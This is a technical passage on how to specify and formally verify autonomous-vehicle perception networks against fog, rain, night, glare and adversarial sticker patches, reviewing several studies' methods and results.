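where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. At 30 mph, with a one-second reaction and a friction of 0.75 for dry asphalt, the result is about 26 metres.

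Fog and a low or absent sun reduced performance most among the weather factors. But in the four cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe in detail from the first set, a parked ambulance partly hiding the sign seems to have caused most of the loss in performance. In clear weather, average confidence passed 0.75 only within 13.55 metres of the sign, which is far too late. Combinations of rain, cloud, fog and darkness changed that distance by only a metre or two. On the rainy night, though, confidence also fell from 0.68 to 0.55 as the car came closer, which could confuse software that had already begun to brake. The researchers report that a significant portion of the scenarios went well but give no pass rate, so these cases don't establish how often failures occur.

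A specification must require detection at a longer distance on wet roads, because rain increases the stopping distance as well as making signs harder to see. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that the stopping distance at 30 mph rises to 50.72 metres on wet asphalt, with a friction coefficient of 0.25, but they judge the rainy scenarios by the dry-road distance. For the shuttle at 25 mph, the same formula gives about 20 metres on dry asphalt and 37 on wet. A detector that finds the sign at 30 metres would therefore meet the dry-road requirement, even though the shuttle could not stop in time on wet asphalt.

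The researchers also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it, once at 10 mph and once at 25 mph. A human drove, and the detectors used only the camera. In the slower run, the detectors' average confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 metres, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered at about 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. In the faster run, average confidence stayed near zero until the car was 19 metres away, the stopping distance at that speed, and reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres. At that distance, according to the formula, a driver would have about 0.4 seconds to react and still stop in time.

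With only one run at each speed, we can't attribute the difference to speed, because the person moving half a step would also change what the camera saw. The test also used general-purpose detectors, not the perception system of a vehicle on sale. Still, people often stand near stop signs in a city district, and both of the shuttle's specifications omit this case because they cover only unobstructed signs.

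Vassilev and colleagues say the growing number of combinations fundamentally limits their approach, and suggest random sampling or a search that concentrates on scenarios where the detectors perform poorly. Their simulator also simplifies weather and omits motion blur, so an exhaustive grid does not guarantee realistic images. Its settings can also be ambiguous. The paper describes a sun ten degrees below the horizon as night in one scenario and as severe glare in another.

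### Severity measured by what people tolerate

If a specification includes fog or frost, engineers must decide how much of it the system has to handle. Hu and colleagues use human vision as the reference, so a change to an image that does not affect people's recognition should not affect the system's either.

They first needed a common scale for different kinds of change. The setting of an image filter does not provide one, because brightening a dark picture can reveal an object while brightening a bright one can wash it out. They defined the visual change Δᵥ between an original image and an altered one as:

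- Δᵥ = 0 if people cannot see the change, or if it improves the image
- Δᵥ = 1 − VIF otherwise

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original image's visual information remains in the altered image. VIF equals 1 when no information is lost, but a Δᵥ close to 1 means that almost all of it is lost. In the paper's examples, one altered car photograph has a Δᵥ of 0.507 and a much more degraded one has 0.985. The measure suits changes that weaken the signal or add noise, such as blur or a change in contrast. It does not suit cases where a person stands in front of a sign, because the person replaces part of the picture.

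To find out how much change people tolerate, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose "car" or "not car". None saw two versions of the same picture. For each of the eight transformations, five people judged each of 1,000 altered photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and five judged each original, for a total of 80,000 answers. The researchers then sorted the pictures by Δᵥ and used a statistical test to find the point at which people began to do significantly worse.

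They turned the results into two kinds of requirement:

- Correctness preservation: the system's accuracy on altered images, up to a threshold t_c, must be at least as high as its accuracy on the originals. Checking this requires correct labels.
- Prediction preservation: the system must keep its original answer on altered images, up to a threshold t_p, at least as often as it does on barely altered ones. This requires no labels, because it compares the system only with itself.

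For "barely altered", they use the 5% of images with the smallest visual change. The thresholds for recognising cars in ImageNet photographs are:

| Transformation | Correctness threshold t_c | Prediction threshold t_p |
|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
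| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |

For frost, a system must be as accurate on frosted images as on the clean ones up to a Δᵥ of 0.84, and must give the same answers as on the clean ones up to 0.91. (For brightness, the paper's text gives 0.8 and 0.86, which differ from the values in its table.) These are large changes. People recognised blurred cars about as well as clear ones even when, by this measure, blur had removed nearly all the visual information.

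The thresholds changed little when the researchers recalculated them from random subsets containing 60% of the images, but they do not transfer to other kinds of picture. On CIFAR-10's tiny photographs, both frost thresholds fell to 0.61. A shuttle maker would have to repeat the experiment with stop signs and pictures from its own camera. The viewing would be fairly quick, since 5,000 glances of 200 milliseconds take less than 17 minutes per transformation.

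Hu and colleagues then checked 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence, partly because a model passes only if its measured loss plus 1.645 standard deviations is zero or less. With Gaussian noise, ResNet50, a widely used network, lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.61, which gives 1.45. At that sample size, a model that lost no accuracy would still fail with a score of 1.00.

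The size of the losses is more informative. On ImageNet, the models lost between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, and some models' answers stayed the same slightly more often than the target required. On CIFAR-10, the losses ranged from 0.8 to 8 points. These are averages over the whole tolerated range, so the error rate may be much higher at its far end.

The comparison also revealed weaknesses in ImageNet-C, an existing test set that applies each transformation at five preset strengths. Its strongest noise, blur and frost settings are milder than what people can tolerate, while its strongest brightness setting exceeds it. One model ranked first under noise by both ImageNet-C accuracy and correctness preservation, but second to last by prediction preservation because it changed its answers more than most of the others.

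### Where the human reference falls short

Like the robustness property for pixel balls, both requirements compare a system's results on altered pictures with its own results on the originals, so a poor system can meet them. In the paper's example, ResNet50 correctly names one in three original pictures and one in three brightened or darkened ones, so it satisfies correctness preservation. A specification for the shuttle would also need a minimum accuracy.

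People also make mistakes, especially at night. A driver may not see a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road until it is too late to stop. If people cannot recognise the pedestrian in the camera image either, that image falls outside the human-tolerated range, and a vehicle that hits the pedestrian can still meet the specification. Legal tests that compare a vehicle with a competent driver have a similar limitation.

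This limit is harder to defend when the vehicle has other sensors. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness hardly affects it, and radar can work through fog that blinds a driver. A specification for the combined system should therefore require more than human vision can deliver. Sensors also fail in ways that human vision does not. Vassilev and colleagues note that droplets in heavy rain can interfere with lidar, and we cannot determine from an experiment with photographs how many missing laser returns are acceptable.

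A limit based on a single 200-millisecond glance at a still picture may be too lenient for driving. The shuttle takes about 2.7 seconds to go from 40 metres to 10 metres from a sign, and a driver can look at the sign for much of that time. On the other hand, the cars in ImageNet photographs are often large and central, while a distant stop sign covers only a few pixels, so the same Δᵥ could hide the sign completely.

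Hu and colleagues tested only classification. They expect the method to work for object detection, with average precision as the performance measure, but left those experiments to future work. In those experiments, participants would have to locate objects as well as name them, and the researchers would have to count false detections.

For camera systems, human performance works best as a minimum standard. If people can recognise a stop sign at a glance through a frosted windscreen, a manufacturer has little excuse for a system that cannot. Measuring human performance also gives the specification a less arbitrary basis for choosing how severe each condition should be. But the specification should not exclude a condition just because people fail in it.

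### From altered pictures to a moving car

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) examined how well results on recorded images predict driving. They collected 72 ways of degrading camera images and lidar data, including snow, glare, blur, noise and missing laser beams. They first applied these to a 128-second recording, then replayed recorded data on the vehicle's computers to measure processing time, and finally altered the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat while it drove itself. The last stage is a closed-loop test, because each steering error changes what the sensors record next.

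The car drove at 20 km/h along a 450-metre city street with parked cars, three curves and no lane markings. It used two separate driving systems. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering commands. The other grouped lidar points into obstacles and planned a path around them.

Steering errors on the recording predicted failures on the road poorly. For the camera system, the rank correlation between steering error and failure rate was 0.56, where 1 would mean that both ranked the perturbations in the same order. None of the five most damaging combinations of perturbation and strength on the recording were among the five worst on the road. A filter that removes the coarse structure of the image caused very little steering error on the recording, but on the road the car crashed after completing 96% of the route.

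The link was weaker still for lidar, with a correlation of 0.40 between lost detections and failures. When the researchers randomly removed lidar points, the system kept only 74% of its detections on average, but the car completed the route at every strength. When they added noise around individual objects, the system kept 97% of its detections, but the car collided at all three strengths. Across the completed runs, the lidar system detected at least 94% of vehicles within five metres on average. But it failed to detect some vehicles for a few frames at a time, and the researchers suspect that even such short gaps can cause a collision. A severity limit based on average detection would not account for these gaps.

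The researchers also selected conditions by processing time, leaving out camera effects that took longer than 33 milliseconds per image. This excluded simulated fog and rain, two of the most obvious conditions to test for a vehicle that drives in bad weather.

The team later drove the full route in real conditions, three times each, with the original camera network and with a version retrained on altered images. The table gives the number of completed runs.

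| Condition | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In glare, every run with the original network ended in a collision, two of them within the first 14% of the route. The network had completed its route with simulated raindrops at the highest setting, but it failed every run with real ones. The real runs used a longer route, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the top setting of a simulated effect may be milder than ordinary rain, and engineers should compare that setting with recordings from the vehicle's own camera before using it as a limit.

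The specification should also list wet roads as a separate condition. If it covered rain only as drops in the air or on the glass, it would miss the two failures on wet ground. ISO's separate entry for the road surface helps prevent this omission.

The retrained network's fifteen completed runs are encouraging but limited evidence, because Lambertenghi and colleagues trained and tested it on the same street with the same car, although in different seasons. The failures are still informative, since a network that performs poorly in glare on the street where it was trained is unlikely to do better elsewhere.

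### Weather records and declared limits

Specification writers can also choose severity using weather records, which show how often each condition occurs where the vehicle will drive. Hu and colleagues sampled the strength of each transformation uniformly from its range, and acknowledge that this may not suit every use, since heavy snow matters less in the tropics. Weather records can correct for such regional differences, but they also make it tempting to ignore rare conditions.

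Suppose the shuttle runs for 4,000 hours a year and the specification covers the mildest 99% of those hours. It leaves out 40 hours, probably the ones with the thickest fog and heaviest rain. If the shuttle meets ten stop signs an hour, it will meet 400 a year in the conditions where it is most likely to fail.

Multiplying the frequencies of separate conditions can also give the wrong answer. If fog is present for 1% of the hours and low sun for 5%, multiplication gives two hours a year with both. But if half of the fog occurs at sunrise, when the sun is low, the true figure is 20 hours. The makers therefore need records of which conditions occur together.

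The third option is to take severity from the limits of the declared ODD. If the ODD allows rain up to a certain rate in millimetres an hour, the specification covers all rain up to that rate, however rare. The limit has to be a physical quantity that the vehicle or its operator can measure, such as a visibility of 40 metres, because nobody can use a simulator setting like "66% fog" to decide when to stop the shuttle.

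The fog limit should depend on the shuttle's speed. With a one-second reaction time on wet asphalt, the shuttle needs about 37 metres to stop from 25 mph but only about 9 metres from 10 mph. Its makers could allow thicker fog at the lower speed if the detector still finds signs and people beyond the stopping distance.

A manufacturer can misuse this approach by shrinking the ODD until the detector passes. Excluding heavy rain is legitimate if the shuttle detects heavy rain and stops safely. If it keeps driving, the exclusion only makes the specification more lenient. ISO notes that a city council buying a transport service can write the ODD itself, so someone other than the manufacturer sets the limits.

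For life-critical decisions, the ODD's declared limits are the best basis for the input set, because they do not leave out a condition merely because it is rare or people cannot see well in it. Weather records can then show which combinations most need testing and whether the ODD fits the place. Experiments with people can reveal a limit that is too mild. If drivers in the district easily read stop signs in rain that the ODD excludes, the shuttle will be parked on many wet days, or somebody will be tempted to run it outside its limits.

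## How can fog, night or glare be written as a set that a verifier can check?

A limit such as "visibility down to 40 metres" tells engineers which fog the shuttle must handle, but a verifier needs to know which pixel values that fog can produce. The usual solution is to put a function g in front of the network. This function takes one or a few numbers s, such as the density of the fog, and returns an image. The specification then becomes

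s ∈ S ⇒ f(g(s)) ∈ Y

where S is the range of the numbers. The input set, called a disturbance family, holds every image that g can produce from S. A verifier treats g and f as one long network with very few inputs. It can use ordinary bound propagation and split the range of s into pieces, instead of dealing with thousands of pixels that vary separately.

The proof covers only the images that g produces, so its value on the road depends on the evidence that they are realistic.

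### Changing a photograph by formula

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, used formulas that alter an existing image. For a brightness change b and a contrast change c, each pixel value x between 0 and 1 becomes

g(x) = min(max((1 + c)x + b, 0), 1)

The min and max keep the result between black and white. ReLUs can express the same function:

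g(x) = ReLU((1 + c)x + b) − ReLU((1 + c)x + b − 1)

For a pixel at 0.5, with c = 0 and b = 0.7, the first term is 1.2 and the second is 0.2, so their difference is 1, which is white. The photograph stays the same, so x is a constant and the formula is one more ReLU layer with b and c as its inputs. Existing verifiers can handle this layer. Hue, saturation and lightness have similar layers.

One of the networks was a small classifier of German traffic signs, with four layers of 256 neurons. When lightness changes were converted into pixel balls, the verifier could certify an average change of only 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the extra layer it certified 0.134, and splitting the range into pieces raised this to 0.332. A search over a grid of lightness values found wrong answers at 0.365 on average, so the proofs came close to the true limit. The tests used 200 images and randomly chosen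 wrong classes, so the range in which no wrong class can win may be smaller.

Rotation is harder because each pixel of a rotated image is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original, and the weights rise and fall sharply as the angle changes. In a single pass, the verifier could certify the sign network for only 0.041 degrees on average. Mohapatra and colleagues show that when this kind of verifier proves a property for a set of images in one pass, it also proves it for every mixture of those images. Mixing widely different rotations can produce an image of another class, so the proof has to fail. The researchers therefore cut the range into half-degree intervals, divided each into 100 parts, and certified 31.5 degrees, while the grid search found failures at 33.4 degrees.

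Some changes can be checked without a verifier, by running the network on every possible version of the image. An image can shift by a whole number of pixels, or lose a square patch, in only finitely many ways, and testing them all took less than 1.5 seconds on average. The 51 brightness levels in the earlier example can also be tested this way. Proofs are useful when a quantity varies continuously, because a network can pass at 30 degrees and at 30.00009 degrees and still fail somewhere between.

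The formula itself is the only evidence that these images are realistic. Brightness and contrast resemble changes in camera exposure, and rotation resembles a camera tilting to one side. Engineers can read the formula and see what it leaves out. For example, it brightens a sunlit wall and a shaded sign in front of it by the same amount, but real sunlight does not. Some of the certified ranges are also of little use for driving. The sign network kept its answer under an average hue shift of about 139 degrees around the colour wheel, which would turn a red stop sign past green.

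### Drawing the image with a second network

Simple formulas cannot show what the road looks like from another position. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, trained a decoder network to generate that view. Their perception network estimates the distance to a lane marking from a front-camera image. The decoder takes the true distance d and the angle θ between the vehicle and the marking, and returns a 16-by-16-pixel image. They trained it on 10,000 black-and-white images from the AirSim driving simulator, each labelled with its distance and angle.

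They then joined the two networks and asked a verifier to prove, for every d and θ in a range:

|f(g(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres

This property compares the network's estimate with the true distance, which is known because it is an input to the decoder. Unlike an ordinary robustness property, it therefore rejects a network that is consistently wrong.

The researchers divided the range into 400 cells. The verifier proved the property in 218 of them, found counterexamples in 56 and reached no result in 126. This took 208 hours, with up to five cells running at a time. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, so engineers know where to collect more images. The network failed close to the line at negative angles and about three metres away at positive angles.

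In a second experiment, the decoder also learned to draw gaps in the line, controlled by a third number. Although Serrano and colleagues doubled the tolerance to half a metre, the verifier proved only 89 of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 88. The two experiments covered different distances and angles, so the gaps may not explain the whole difference in results.

The reported evidence of realism is a structural similarity of 0.823 between the decoder's images and the simulator's, where 1 means identical. This score doesn't show whether the line is in the right place. If the decoder draws it 20 centimetres too far to the left, the verifier compares the network's estimate with the wrong distance and may reject a good network or certify a bad one. The two networks also learned from the same 10,000 images, so anything missing from those images is probably missing from both networks.

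In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) applied the idea to networks that steer. They trained an autoencoder, which compresses each greyscale image of 80 by 64 pixels into eight numbers and then redraws the image from them. The verifier searches over these eight numbers. They have no fixed meaning, such as distance or angle, so Parameshwaran and Wang grouped images by steering value and marked out the region where each group's numbers typically lie. One property then requires the network to steer right for every image the autoencoder generates from the right-turn region.

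α,β-CROWN proved all five properties for both of their steering networks on clean images, each in less than a second. Working directly on pixels took it three to five seconds for the two properties they compared. When brightness varied between 50% and 150% of the original, the larger network, ResNet18, no longer met one of the two properties about steering to the correct side.

Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the network steers almost the same way for a redrawn image as for the original, and aim for a difference of about 1%. This is a better test here than visual similarity because it measures the network's output. But engineers can measure the difference only on images they have, while the verifier also searches images the decoder generates between them. The regions extend only two standard deviations from the average, so they also leave out unusual images.

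Another problem is that one formula in the paper selects the images for each region using the output of the network being tested. Taken literally, this means that if the network steers left on a right-hand bend, that image is excluded from the right-turn region, and the proof cannot reveal the error. Elsewhere, the paper describes using steering values recorded from the simulator's autopilot, which would avoid this.

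The VNN-COMP benchmark that generates images of a vehicle ahead from five numbers has a related weakness. According to Ladner and colleagues, the network that estimates the distance is the discriminator that trained the generator by telling real images from fake ones, not an independent perception system. The discriminator also scores how real each image looks, but the property does not use this score, so an image that the discriminator rates as fake still counts.

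### Blending two simulated images

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, needed neither a formula for the weather nor a trained generator. They used CARLA, a driving simulator, to record each camera position on a route twice, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or with a low sun. Then they mixed the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

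At s = 0 the image is clear, and at s = 1 the condition is at full strength. A pixel that is 0.40 in the clear image and 0.80 in full fog is 0.564 at s = 0.41. The blends form a straight line between the two images, so any mixture of blends is also a blend, and the problem with rotated images does not arise.

The simulator provides evidence that the two end images are realistic, because Ghalan and colleagues checked that the images recorded at each position matched what the network had received while driving. They had no such check for the images in between.

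They had first tried a standard formula for fog:

pixel = clear × t + A(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance to the object, β is the density of the fog, A is its brightness and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. On the road area of the image, this formula matched CARLA's fog with an R² of 0.848, so it explained about 85% of the variation in pixel values. The researchers still rejected it because the network's steering changed far more in the formula's fog than in CARLA's. A formula can match well on average but be wrong in the few pixels that matter most, such as those along the lane markings. With this formula, the verifier might have rejected a network that drives well in the simulator's fog. Formulas for night failed the same steering comparison.

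Judging a set of images by its effect on the network is sound, and other constructions would benefit from it. But the comparison was with CARLA's simulated fog, so it doesn't show whether the formula or the simulator is closer to real fog.

Real photographs did not work either, because the ACDC dataset's bad-weather and clear-weather photographs of the same places come from separate drives, so the camera position and the scene also differ. The researchers left out rain because CARLA renders it with some randomness, which a blend between two fixed images cannot represent.

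### From lane width to steering tolerance

These networks turn a camera image directly into a steering angle, so the output property can be a limit on that angle. A network that detects objects or lanes needs an extra step to connect its errors with the vehicle's motion.

Ghalan and colleagues worked back from the lane. It is 3.500 metres wide, and the simulated Tesla Model 3 is 2.164 metres wide with its mirrors. A centred car therefore has

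(3.500 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 metres

of room on each side. The next step is to find the constant steering error Δ that uses up this room in T seconds:

1. At speed v, a car with wheelbase L turns at an extra rate of vΔ/L, so after t seconds its heading is wrong by vΔt/L.
2. It then drifts sideways at v times the heading error, or v²Δt/L.
3. Over T seconds, the drift adds up to y = v²T²Δ/(2L).

The car travels at 8.9408 metres a second (20 mph), its wheelbase is 3.005 metres and T is 1.85 seconds. Setting y to 0.668 gives

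Δ = 2 × 3.005 × 0.668 / (8.9408² × 1.85²) ≈ 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees

The network expresses steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, so the tolerance is 0.84 / 70 = 0.0120.

T is how long a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. Instead of measuring T directly, the researchers chose 1.85 seconds to fit the steering error at which laps on the highway route began to fail. They then used the same value for the other road. Because the formula squares T, lowering it to 1.5 seconds would raise the tolerance by about half, to 0.0183.

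The specification compares a network's steering on each blended image with its steering on the clear image at the same position. The difference, averaged over the whole route, must stay within this tolerance, between −0.0120 and 0.0120, for every choice of strengths.

They had first used the worst single frame instead, but that test rejected networks that drove cleanly. An average over the route can be too lenient. Suppose fog makes the network turn the wheels to the full 70 degrees at one of the arterial route's 133 positions and changes nothing at the rest. The average change is only 0.53 degrees, well within the tolerance of 0.84. Errors to the left on one part of the route can also cancel errors to the right on another. An average over each short stretch of road would avoid both problems, but it would require images from positions closer together.

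Using the clear image as the reference is lenient too. A network that ignores the camera and always steers straight shows no difference in any condition, so it would be certified for fog, night and low sun. Ghalan and colleagues exclude such networks by also requiring each network to complete the route in clear conditions. For the clear condition, the difference is zero by definition, so every network passes, and they rightly call that certificate vacuous.

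### Proofs compared with laps

The two roads were a highway loop and an arterial road with tighter bends. For each road, the researchers trained one network on clear images only and another on all four conditions. The highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs, and the arterial networks have 50,944 and 101,888. The car drove three laps in each condition and failed if it ever left its lane.

The verifier divided the range of s into 16 pieces at every position and bounded the steering for each piece. With only four pieces, one bound was 1.07 times the tolerance. Each case took a few minutes on a graphics processor, about as long as driving it in the simulator.

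The table gives the car's greatest distance from the lane centre, converted from feet, next to the result of the proof. The limit is 0.67 metres.

| Road | Training | Condition | Greatest distance (m) | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear | Clear | 0.28 | Vacuous |
| Highway | Clear | Fog | 0.40 | Certified |
| Highway | Clear | Night | Left lane | Not certified |
| Highway | Clear | Low sun | Left lane | Not certified |
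| Highway | All four | Clear | 0.12 | Vacuous |
| Highway | All four | Fog | 0.11 | Certified |
| Highway | All four | Night | 0.26 | Certified |
| Highway | All four | Low sun | 0.16 | Certified |
| Arterial | Clear | Clear | 0.42 | Vacuous |
| Arterial | Clear | Fog | Left lane | Not certified |
| Arterial | Clear | Night | Left lane | Not certified |
| Arterial | Clear | Low sun | Left lane | Not certified |
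| Arterial | All four | Clear | 0.40 | Vacuous |
| Arterial | All four | Fog | 0.59 | Not certified |
| Arterial | All four | Night | 0.30 | Not certified |
| Arterial | All four | Low sun | 0.67 | Certified |

Without the vacuous rows, the proofs and the laps agree in 10 of 12 cases. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane but the verifier did not certify the network. More importantly, no car driven by a certified network left its lane.

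However, only five of the certificates cover a disturbance, and four of them come from the highway, where the researchers also chose T. The fifth is for the arterial road in low sun, where the car used all of its room in the lane. With the same network on the same road at night, the car used less than half of its room but was not certified. So the average steering error is a poor guide to how close the car comes to leaving its lane.

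The verifier can treat each of the 133 arterial positions separately, because the highest possible average is the average of the highest values at each position. With 16 pieces per position, it needs 2,128 sets of bounds. Testing every combination by driving would be impractical, since Ghalan and colleagues point out that trying ten strengths at each position would give 10^133 combinations.

### Failures between clear and full strength

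The study's main result concerns the arterial network trained only on clear images. With 1 as the tolerance, its average steering error was:

| Condition | At full strength | Worst single strength | Where the worst occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01 | s = 0.41 |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87 | s = 0.60 |

A check at full strength alone would have passed the network in both conditions. At an intermediate strength, the same network exceeds the tolerance.

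It may seem odd that a weaker disturbance can have a larger effect. A toy network shows how this happens. Suppose its steering error is

ReLU(s) − 2 × ReLU(s − 0.5)

The error is 0 at s = 0, rises to 0.5 at s = 0.5 and returns to 0 at s = 1, because the second ReLU becomes active only at s = 0.5 and then cancels the first. Testing only s = 0 and s = 1 would find no error. In a real network, thousands of ReLUs switch on and off at different fog strengths, so engineers can't assume that the strongest fog causes the largest error.

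In four of the six arterial cases, the worst strength was well away from the full condition. This happened in none of the highway cases, so driving at full strength there would have revealed every failure that a single strength could cause.

The car left its lane on every attempted lap in fog and in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to the intermediate strengths, but the laps don't support that explanation because they tested each condition only at full strength, where the average error was within tolerance. They show that the tolerance missed two failures at full strength. The average may have hidden a large error at one bend, or the car may have drifted slightly and then received images from positions that the proof did not cover. The verifier rejected the network because of the errors predicted at intermediate strengths, and nobody has yet driven it at those strengths. The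 researchers call for such tests and describe this part of their evidence as preliminary.

The fog figure of 1.01 is also very close to the limit of 1, and shortening T by 0.02 seconds would bring it below that limit. The low-sun figure has more margin and stays above 1 until T falls to about 1.35 seconds.

This finding also relied less on proof than the paper's title suggests. Anyone with the images can run the network on blends at many strengths and see where the average is highest. A proof is needed to show that no strength between the tested ones exceeds the tolerance.

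The two arterial cases in which the network drove well without a certificate have a different explanation. For the network trained on all four conditions, no single strength of fog or night exceeded the tolerance. The average exceeded it only when the strength could change from one position to the next, reaching 1.179 for fog and −1.210 for night. The researchers found actual combinations of strengths that produce these values, so loose bounds did not cause the failures. CARLA applies the same fog to the whole road, and no single drive in it could reproduce these averages.

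Real fog can be patchy, so the specification should include some variation along the road. The worst case allows too much variation, because the fog can thicken or clear completely every 14 metres in whatever way harms the steering most. Limiting the change between neighbouring positions would be more realistic.

### What the blends leave out

Blending a clear image with a foggy one cannot reproduce thinner fog at every distance. Suppose that in full fog 70% of the light from an object 10 metres away reaches the camera. The fog formula then gives 24% for a sign at 40 metres. At half the density, the figures are 84% and 49%, but a half-strength blend gives 85% and 62%, which makes the sign too clear. A stronger blend can match the sign, but it makes the nearer object too faint.

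The difference is easier to see for low sun. On the arterial road, CARLA's low sun puts the whole road in the shadow of the surrounding land. As the real sun sinks, the edge of that shadow moves across the road, but in the blend the complete shadow is there from the start and only gets darker. Despite its name, this condition contains no glare. The researchers list glare as future work, along with rain, snow and dust, so no set of this kind has yet been tested for a sun that dazzles the camera.

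The proof covers strengths between those tested, but not positions along the road between the images. The verifier used one image for every eighth steering command, or about one every 14 metres, so a short patch of worn lane marking could lie between two images. The images also show the road only from where the car drove in the recording, so the proof doesn't cover the view after fog has made the car drift half a metre to one side.

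All the evidence comes from a simulator, and whether simulated driving can support a safety case is a separate question. The network only steered, while a conventional controller held the speed at 20 mph. The permitted steering error is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at the shuttle's 25 mph it would fall to 0.0077 if T stayed the same. The arterial network's error in full fog, which was 0.69 times the permitted error at 20 mph, would then be 1.08 times it.

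The results may also be hard to repeat, and a proof for one road is weak evidence for another. The researchers trained 16 more networks for the arterial road on all four conditions, and none passed a somewhat stricter driving test. Every network that reached the fog laps failed on them. The researchers could not explain the failures by network size or image resolution. They suspect the road itself, whose tightest bends have about half the radius of the highway's.

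### How far these methods are from production networks

Cheng and colleagues describe driving networks that take images with millions of pixels and can contain millions of neurons, whereas the sign network that Mohapatra and colleagues verified has about a thousand neurons. Mohapatra and colleagues' method adds only one simple layer, so the amount of computation depends mainly on the network being verified. However, checking rotation for a single image already required splitting the range of rotations into thousands of pieces.

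When a generator defines the set, the verifier has to analyse the generator as well as the perception network. More realistic generators are usually larger, so they take longer to verify. Serrano and colleagues needed more than eight days for images of 16 by 16 pixels, and considered poor scaling the main drawback of their approach. Newer tools are much faster. Parameshwaran and Wang verified ResNet18, a standard image network, in about a second, and the generator benchmark in VNN-COMP includes networks with up to 68 million parameters.

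Small images and simple outputs are therefore now clearer obstacles than the number of parameters. The images in these two cases are at most 80 by 64 pixels, too small to show a distant stop sign clearly. The networks produce only one or two numbers, while a production system has to report every vehicle, person and sign around the car.

The blends add almost nothing to the network, so they take the least computation to verify of the three constructions. Even so, the highway networks receive only 84 by 28 pixels, less than 1% of the pixels the simulated camera records. More encouragingly, the largest network that Ghalan and colleagues verified has almost as many ReLUs as their "teacher" network, which has 107,000. They had used the teacher only for training because they expected verification to require a smaller network.

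Combining conditions would quickly increase the computation needed. If fog, darkness and the height of the sun each had to be split into 16 pieces, every position would need 4,096 sets of bounds. For 133 positions, that makes about 545,000 sets, compared with 2,128 for one condition, and the ODD may list many more than three conditions.

Verifying only the last layers, as Cheng and colleagues did with Audi's network, takes much less computation and needs no artificial images. But the guarantee is statistical, because it depends on the small second network to detect the condition. If γ is the probability that an image shows the condition but the small network misses it, the proof holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the main network behaves safely on the training images that the small network misses.

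This approach may not work well for fog. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the last layers of a network discard whatever does not affect its output. A network that handles fog well may have removed most traces of it by those layers, leaving little for the small network to recognise.

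## Which deliberate attacks should the specification cover?

Engineers can use weather records to weigh a failure in fog or low sun by how often it will happen. They can't do this for an attack, because the attacker chooses the conditions. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses a stop sign for one in a billion of the patterns that a small sticker could carry. Dirt and graffiti would almost never produce such a pattern, but an attacker searching by computer may find one, print it and leave it on the sign for weeks. The specification therefore has to cover the worst case for attacks, by requiring correct output whatever the attacker does within stated means.

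### Describing the attacker

An attacker's means are access, budget and physical reach. Access is what the attacker knows about the network. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) separates attackers who have the network from those who don't. An attacker without it can develop an attack on a similar network and hope that it works on the target too, or query the target and learn from its scores or final answers.

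The attacker's access to the network matters a great deal in a test, because a failed attack shows only that one attacker with certain knowledge did not succeed. A proof holds regardless of access, even if the attacker has a full copy of the network.

The input set depends on how large the attacker's changes can be, how many the attacker can make, and where. Someone on foot can put a sticker on a sign or a poster on a wall, but can't reach the image data inside the vehicle. Protecting that data is a matter for ordinary computer security. Attacks that dazzle the camera or send false echoes to the lidar would need separate input sets.

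### From a sticker to an input set

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, define the set of images that an attacker can make from a clean image x as

A(x) = {r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ z : r ∈ R, z any image}

Here r is a grid with 0 inside the patch and 1 everywhere else, R contains one such grid for each possible patch position, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker can choose any pixel values inside the patch but can't change the rest of the image. A pixel ball instead allows a small change to every pixel. For a 5 by 5 pixel patch on a 32 by 32 colour image, the set contains about 10^183 images.

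Researchers usually give the patch size as a share of the image, often 2% or 2.4%. If the image shows only the sign, a 2.4% patch is a sticker about 12 centimetres wide on a 75-centimetre stop sign. But if a camera with a 60-degree view records the whole street, a patch covering 2% of the frame is about 1.2 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres, enough to hide the whole sign.

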